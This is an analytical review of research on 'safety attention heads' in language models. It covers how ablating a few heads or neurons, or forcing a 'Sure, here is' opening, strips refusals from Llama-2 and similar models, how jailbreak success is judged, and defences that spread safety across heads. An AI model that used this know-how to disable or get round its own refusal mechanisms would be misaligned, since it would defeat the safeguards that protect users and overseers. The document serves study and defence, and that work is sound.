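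Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the model could recover after starting to comply with a harmful request. They forced its reply to begin with "Sure, here is", a simple jailbreak that Llama-2-7b-chat often corrects partway through. The ASR was 35–47% with the forced opening alone and 68–76% when ablation was added, so ablation seems to weaken later corrections as well as the initial refusal.

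### From one request to a whole dataset

A head that matters for one request may be irrelevant to another. To find heads that matter across many requests, Zhou and coauthors wrote a second version of Ships that compares hidden states instead of token probabilities.

They run all the harmful requests through the model and stack the hidden states from the last layer into a matrix M, with one row per request. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites M as a product of three matrices, UΣVᵀ. The columns of U describe the main patterns in the data, with the strongest first. The authors keep the first r columns, repeat the procedure with head h ablated to get a second set, Uₕ, and measure the angles between the two sets:

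Ships(Q, h) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φᵣ, where φₖ = arccos(σₖ)

Here Q is the set of requests, and σₖ is the k-th singular value of UᵀUₕ, using only the retained columns of U and Uₕ. The φs are the principal angles. If the leading patterns span the same space before and after ablation, every angle is zero. The more ablation rotates that space, the larger the angles and the score.

Like the first version, this score does not show whether ablating a head makes the model refuse more or less. It could also miss heads that affect refusal. Each column of U contains one number per request, so the angles reflect how the requests' hidden states relate to one another. If ablating a head rotated all the hidden states in the same way, U would not change and the score would be zero, even if the model now answered every request it had refused. In practice, the highest-scoring heads do strongly affect refusal.

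The Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, or Sahara, uses this score to build a group of heads:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. Ablate the heads already in the group together with one candidate, calculate the dataset score, and repeat for every candidate in the model.
3. Add the candidate with the highest score to the group.
4. Return to step 2 until the group reaches its target size, usually no more than five.

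Because Sahara never reconsiders an earlier choice, it needs only about 3,000 tests to select a group of three from Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 heads. Testing every possible group of three would take about 178 million. However, this approach can overlook redundant heads. If either of two heads can do the same job, ablating one alone changes little, so the algorithm may never select either.

### How many heads matter

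The table gives the rise in ASR, in percentage points, when the authors ablated the heads that the dataset version had selected.

| Model and dataset | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Malicious Instruct | 63 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, JailbreakBench | 58 | 65 | 68 | 62 | 63 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, Malicious Instruct | 13 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
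| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, JailbreakBench | 24 | 29 | 41 | 35 | 36 |

In Llama-2-7b-chat, ablating one fixed head raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 63 and 58 points, almost as much as choosing the best head separately for each request, which raised it by 66 and 62. The fixed-head result is stronger evidence for a general safety head than the per-request result, because the same ablation worked on a whole dataset.

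The effect peaks at about three heads. Zhou and his colleagues attribute the later decline to damage. With more heads ablated, the model starts to produce meaningless strings, which they count as failed attacks, so the decline doesn't mean that the model has become safer. The effect on Vicuna is smaller and less regular, and it peaks at two heads on Malicious Instruct.

Zhou and colleagues also ablated the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time and measured the attack success rate on JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. Most ablations made almost no difference. The few heads that mattered were the same in both datasets, and the most important was head 26 in layer 2. This test doesn't rely on Ships to choose the heads, so it is the best evidence in the paper that only a few heads have a large effect on their own. It can't rule out that a larger number matter only in combination.

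### Comparison with earlier methods

Earlier researchers had also located parts of a model that support refusal, but they had to change much more of the model. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. Ablating three attention heads produced an attack success rate of 72% while modifying 0.018% of the parameters. ActSVD, which works on low-rank parts of the weight matrices, reached 73% by modifying about 5%. A method that finds individual neurons reached 64%, also with about 5%, and one that prunes layers reached 58% with about 3%.

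This is an improvement of a little over two orders of magnitude, since 5 divided by 0.018 is about 280 and 3 divided by 0.018 is about 170. Zhou and colleagues describe it as three orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 1,000.

The percentage modified depends on which parameters are counted. One head's query matrix in this model contains 4,096 × 128 numbers, or about 0.008% of the total, which is close to the paper's 0.006% per head. The paper's figure therefore seems to count only the matrix that the method rescales. A whole head also has key and value matrices and a share of the layer's output matrix, so three whole heads make up about 0.09% of the model. That is still less than a fiftieth of 5%, so the method isolates a much smaller part of the model than the earlier ones.

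Ships is also faster than two existing ways of ranking heads. Zhou and colleagues report that it takes 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), and they estimate from partial runs that the existing methods would take about 850. They assume that those methods need a full reply for every ablation, because a reply can't be judged harmful until the model has written it. A 128-token reply takes up to 128 passes through the model, while Ships needs only one pass per request, which accounts for most of the difference.

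The saving therefore comes mainly from using a quick substitute for harmfulness, and the older methods could use one too. ACDC, one of the two, removes connections from a model one by one and, according to Yu and colleagues, itself uses KL divergence. They now criticise heuristic searches, including Sahara, as often slow and unstable. Their replacement uses gradient descent to learn which components matter and takes about 30 minutes.

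### What the attack success rate measures

All these ASR figures come from the simplest kind of judge, a list of about 40 words and phrases that mark a reply as a refusal. Four months earlier, in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou and colleagues had rejected this kind of judge because they found it had "very low accuracy", and used GPT-4 instead. They had seen models apologise or give a disclaimer, then continue with "However" and answer the harmful request.

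For the attention-head paper, they returned to keywords but adapted the list. Ablation had changed the models' style, so they read some of the outputs and added words that had become common in refusals. They also counted a reply as harmless if it repeated the same string many times, or if it was shorter than 32 tokens and so, in their view, not a full answer.

These filters address a weakness in ordinary keyword matching, which, as *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out, counts unusually worded refusals and noise, such as a row of hash signs, as successful attacks. An ablated model is especially likely to produce noise. The added words and filters can only turn successes into failures, so the reported rates are lower than a shorter list would have given.

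The judge can still be wrong in both directions. Its list includes "However", "illegal", "crime" and "responsible", so a detailed harmful answer that uses one of these words counts as a refusal. The disclaimers that worried the authors in June would have this effect, although that concern was mainly about elaborate jailbreaks and the attention-head experiments mostly used plain requests. A fluent reply that is vague, wrong or off topic can also count as a success, because the filters catch only short or repetitive replies.

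A later comparison with human judgement shows how much this matters. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied five jailbreaks to 200 AdvBench requests and had five graduate students assess the replies. On Llama-2-7B, keyword matching gave success rates of 33.5% to 88%, while the human judges gave 4% to 15.5%. On Vicuna-7B, keyword matching gave 70.5% to 94% and the human judges 2% to 20.5%. A model judge, using a prompt from the same source as the one Zhou's team adapted in June, came much closer to the human judges on Llama-2-7B, at 2% to 21.5%.

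Applying the same ratio to Zhou's 64% would not correct it. Jailbreaks often distort the original request and so produce irrelevant answers, which a plain request to an ablated model may not. Liu and colleagues also counted a reply as a success only if it gave detailed and accurate help, and they didn't use Zhou's longer list or filters. But their results show that the absence of refusal phrases is weak evidence of useful harmful content, even in the two model families that Zhou's team tested.

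The 64% is therefore best read as the share of requests for which the model wrote a reasonably long, non-repetitive reply with no listed sign of refusal. The rise from 4% under the same judge is good evidence that ablation removes refusals, but it doesn't show how often harmful answers replaced them. In one of the paper's tests, an ablated model given a detailed safety prompt repeated part of the prompt instead of refusing or answering.

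Regrading the same outputs with better judges could now settle this. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. One of the datasets came from the developers of JADES, but JADES also did best on the other.

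Researchers still use keyword judges because they are free and give the same result every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies one to about 215,000 replies, but also reports a model's verdicts so that readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the judge. In *SafeSeek*, Zhou and co-authors replaced the keyword list with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a later version of Llama Guard.

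## What safety heads do, and whether refusal depends on them

In Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they disabled a head. When they disabled the same heads for every request, making a head's attention uniform (undifferentiated attention) stopped most refusals, while removing almost all of its output (scaling contribution) stopped hardly any. The table gives the rise in attack success rate (ASR) in percentage points, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

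| Model and choice of heads | Dataset | Undifferentiated attention | Scaling contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, same heads for every request | Malicious Instruct | 68 | 2 |
| Llama-2, same heads for every request | JailbreakBench | 63 | 0 |
| Llama-2, heads chosen per request | Malicious Instruct | 46 | 22 |
| Llama-2, heads chosen per request | JailbreakBench | 50 | 30 |
| Vicuna, same heads for every request | Malicious Instruct | 11 | 13 |
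| Vicuna, same heads for every request | JailbreakBench | 33 | 8 |

This is odd, because scaling contribution removes everything a head adds to the hidden state, including any information about harm. If refusal depended on that information, removing it should have stopped refusals too. In Vicuna the contrast is weaker, and on Malicious Instruct the two ablations had about the same effect.

### Missing information or a misleading signal

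Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract the harmful features of a request. A head that attends equally to every token can't do this, so the model treats a harmful request as harmless. They attribute the weak effect of scaling contribution, which suppresses a head's output, to the redundancy of large models. A head's influence may persist after its output is gone, so the test may make the head look unimportant when it isn't.

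But redundancy should help under both ablations. A head with uniform attention has also stopped extracting harmful features, and whatever makes up for that loss in one case should do so in the other. Scaling contribution suppresses the head's output, while undifferentiated attention replaces it with an average that later layers would not normally receive from that head. This unusual signal may be what disrupts refusal. If so, a malfunctioning head could stop the model from refusing even though the model could still refuse if the head were removed.

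That is an inference from Zhou's results, but Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, make a very similar argument about newer models. They ranked heads by how much attention each gives to the system prompt, then set the outputs of up to 20 of the top-ranked heads to zero in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each model, at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals turned into compliance. But inputs that redirected attention in the layers with the most top-ranked heads made Mistral comply with 36% of 200 harmful requests, Llama-3 with 30% and Gemma with only 1%. They conclude that a model can compensate for a missing head but can't detect a corrupted signal.

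Their comparison is hard to interpret because heads that attend to the system prompt may not be the ones that matter most for refusal, and the altered inputs could affect every head in the model. Zhou's comparison has a similar problem. The search chose heads separately for each ablation, and the two top-ten lists for Llama-2 shared very few heads. The test that disabled all 1,024 heads one at a time used only undifferentiated attention, so the published results don't show what happens to refusal when head 26 of layer 2, the most important head in that test, loses its output.

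There is also some evidence for redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request in Llama-2, shrinking the output of the top head raised the ASR by only 7 and 3 points on the two datasets, while shrinking the top three raised it by 32 and 41. This would be expected if several heads could compensate for one another. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) also reports heads in several models whose removal raises the ASR, although the tests used jailbreak prompts, where refusal may already be close to failing. Both explanations are probably partly right.

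A better test would change the same head's output in different ways. Researchers could set the output to zero, or replace it with the head's average output over many ordinary requests, which would remove information about the current request without giving later layers a very unusual input. They could also add the uniform-attention output to the head's normal output. This would remove nothing, so any fall in refusals would have to come from the added signal. If refusals continued under the first two changes but fell under the third, the misleading-signal explanation would be much stronger. If refusals fell when the average replaced the output, the head's information would matter. Testing for redundancy would require disabling the likely backup heads at the same time.

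### Pre-training and general ability

Zhou and colleagues argue that safety heads come largely from pre-training. They first point out that the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 overlap considerably, whichever ablation the researchers use. But both models started from the same base model, so their heads probably share many properties, including ones unrelated to safety. Repeating the search with harmless requests would show whether the overlap is specific to harmful requests.

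In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model and kept all the other weights. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the aligned one, so the changes alignment had made to the attention weights were mostly unnecessary for refusal.

This result doesn't show that the base model has heads that specialise in detecting harm, because a head that gathers the main content words of any request could support refusal just as well. The base model has had no training in refusing, so the combined model's refusals must depend heavily on what alignment changed outside attention. The experiment therefore supports a role for pre-training, but suggests that a model learns to refuse mainly outside its attention heads.

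To test whether the safety heads also do general work, Zhou and colleagues disabled them and measured performance on five tasks covering reading comprehension, logical inference, commonsense reasoning and science questions. They found only small losses. With undifferentiated attention, scores were typically higher than after two standard pruning methods, which make a model smaller by deleting less important weights. With scaling contribution, scores were closer to those of the pruned models, so the heads chosen for that ablation may do more general work.

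The authors take this as evidence that safety heads are primarily responsible for safety. The result makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation for the loss of refusals. However, all five tasks have short, fixed answers, so a model could do well on them while getting worse at following instructions or writing long replies. This possibility is worth testing because meaningless strings appeared when the researchers disabled larger groups of heads.

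### Heads that contribute to the refusal direction

A different way of ranking heads leads to a different part of the model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang and colleagues start from the refusal direction. At a given layer, this is

r = μ − ν

where μ is the average hidden state over a set of harmful prompts and ν is the average over harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that removing this single direction from a model's hidden states largely stops it refusing. To score head h, Huang's team take its output Oₕ at the last token and measure how much of it lies along r:

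sₕ = |Oₕ · r| ÷ ‖r‖

In Llama-2, heads 0 and 1 of layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 of layer 16 ranked among the highest for all 50 AdvBench requests tested. Zhou's most important head was in layer 2. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the score used to rank the heads in layers 12 and 16 measures only what a head contributes directly. An early head could score low and still affect refusal by changing the information that later heads receive. The score's use of absolute values is a weakness, because a head that pushes against refusal scores as high as one that pushes towards it.

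Huang and colleagues then masked the outputs of the top heads for each request, a method close to scaling contribution. Their published examples of harmful answers involve masking 20 to 50 heads, whereas Zhou's team needed to change only one when using undifferentiated attention. This again suggests that models can compensate for missing outputs until many are gone. But masking dozens of heads can also cause broader damage. In Qwen-7B-Chat, 4% of replies expressed uncertainty about what the user meant when 100 heads were masked, and 46% did at 200. The paper doesn't compare these results with masking the same number of random heads, so it is hard to tell how much the effect depends on which heads are masked.

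Huang and colleagues see the concentration of safety in a small share of heads as a weakness and propose a training method to spread it out. They fine-tune the model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions, switching off each head with a probability of 50%. They double the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. Because any head may be switched off, the model should learn to use many heads to refuse. They also train it on harmless instructions with every head switched on, to preserve its usefulness.

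The table gives the share of replies that Llama-Guard-3-8B judged harmful, before and after this training, under the four attacks in the study.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
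| Qwen-2 | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

These very large improvements had only small side effects. Most scores on general tests changed by less than two points. Three models refused slightly fewer harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and Llama-2's refusal rate on such requests rose by two points.

It is less clear that spreading safety across heads caused the improvement. The comparison is with the original models, which had received no extra safety training. Fine-tuning a model on the same examples without switching off heads would show how much the dropout contributed. Harmful replies did increase much more gradually in the trained models as more heads were masked, but the same might happen in a model that refuses more firmly in general.

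### Heads compared with neurons

In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues attach an on/off switch to each part of a model, rather than assuming that safety is located in attention heads. They learn the switch settings by gradient descent. Because each switch can only be 0 or 1 when the model runs, gradient descent would normally have no slope to follow. The researchers therefore store a continuous number for each switch, round it when the model runs, and calculate the updates as if they hadn't rounded it.

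They train two sets of switches together. One selects a circuit that should refuse harmful requests, and the other selects the rest of the model, which should answer them. Penalties discourage overlap between the two and keep the safety circuit small. Unlike Sahara, which adds one head at a time, this method adjusts all the switches at once, so it can find parts that matter only in combination.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depend heavily on which parts the method can remove. AgentHarm, which was not used to train the switches, is a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

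| Parts removed | ASR, familiar type of request | ASR, AgentHarm | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | – |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | −5.5 |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | −10.4 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.5 |

Removing heads alone stops many refusals, even though it only takes away their outputs. But it requires removing about 91 of the model's 1,024 heads, compared with one to five in Zhou's earlier experiments. Removing a much smaller share of neurons works better and does less damage to general knowledge. Heads therefore don't seem to be the most important place to disrupt refusal in this model, which is consistent with the earlier finding that an aligned model can refuse with its base model's attention weights.

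The neuron result doesn't rule out a central role for attention. "Neuron" normally means a unit in the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, but *SafeSeek* also counts individual outputs of the attention matrices. The 0.32% may therefore contain parts of many heads. Restricting the switches to the feed-forward networks would settle this. The researchers also used a somewhat different training objective for heads alone, so 60% may not be the most that removing heads can achieve.

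Yu and colleagues also ran the small safety circuit alone, removing over 98% of the neurons and over 99% of the heads, and found an ASR of 0%. They conclude that the circuit is sufficient for refusal. However, the ASR might be 0% because a model with so little left can't write anything harmful, or even anything coherent. Its replies to harmless requests would better show whether the circuit refuses only harmful ones.

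### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with hidden states suggest that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, so different heads might support each one. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for heads that behave differently when a jailbreak succeeds. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and traced it backwards through the heads' value and output matrices to estimate how much each earlier head contributes to it. They compared these contributions across harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks of those same harmful requests. Only 2–3% of about 10,000 attack samples yielded a usable pair of a refused request and its successful jailbreak, leaving 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

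About 20 heads in each model responded to plain harmful requests but much less to the jailbreaks. More than 60% of these heads were in the first four layers, as is Zhou's head in layer 2. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mostly in layers 5 to 12, became more active under the jailbreaks. A larger group, 80 heads in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2, responded to harmful requests and changed little when a jailbreak was added.

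To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues subtracted a refusal signal from their outputs while the model processed plain harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Doing it to about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. The effect therefore depends on which heads are changed, which supports Zhou's claim that a few early heads can have a large effect on refusal.

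But subtracting a signal pushes a head's output away from refusal instead of just removing it. Like undifferentiated attention, the experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model needs these heads to refuse or whether their altered output merely interferes with refusal. Yin and colleagues describe suppressing the early heads as sufficient for a jailbreak, but not as the only way that real attacks work.

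The evidence that the more active heads preserve the model's recognition of harm is weaker. Suppressing them during a jailbreak reduced average activity in the middle layers by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. But the jailbreaks had already reduced it by about 44% and 28%, respectively, compared with plain harmful requests, so a good deal of the original signal was gone before these heads were suppressed.

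The researchers also divided each head's activity among the tokens of the prompt. The words of the harmful request had similar, small effects on both groups of heads. The words of the jailbreak template accounted for most of the difference between the groups, lowering activity in the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raising it in the others by about the same amount. The heads whose activity rose may therefore be responding more to an unusual prompt than to harm. Zhou's jailbreak classifiers have the same problem, and putting harmless requests into the same templates would help to resolve it.

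Some information about harm does seem to survive. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads a model's internal activity without any further training. Its average F1 score across ten datasets was 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.752 with Llama-2. F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. WildGuard, a dedicated safety model, scored 0.880. The detector uses many more components than the two groups of heads, so its success doesn't show that those heads are responsible.

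Using these results to separate recognition from refusal has a more basic problem. Yin and colleagues measured every head against the refusal direction, and Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 this direction had little in common with the one for harmfulness. Activity that persists along the refusal direction after refusal has failed therefore isn't a direct measure of whether the model recognises harm.

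In *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Chu, Sun and Weng explicitly distinguish "detection heads", which are highly sensitive to harmful prompts, from "refusal heads", which contribute to the tendency to refuse. Scaling both groups raised the share of safe replies from Llama-3 from 77% to 99% under the GCG attack and from 15% to 99% under the ADV-LLM attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), another defence, also rescales selected heads, but it learns which ones to use and adjusts the scaling to each request.

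Such results show that changing heads can make a model safer. They don't show that the detection heads and refusal heads have separate jobs, because Chu and colleagues scaled both groups in the enhanced model. Disabling one group at a time would be a better test, especially if researchers also asked the model whether each request was harmful. If the jobs are separate, disabling the refusal heads should make the model comply with harmful requests while still identifying them as harmful, and disabling the detection heads should impair both refusal and identification.
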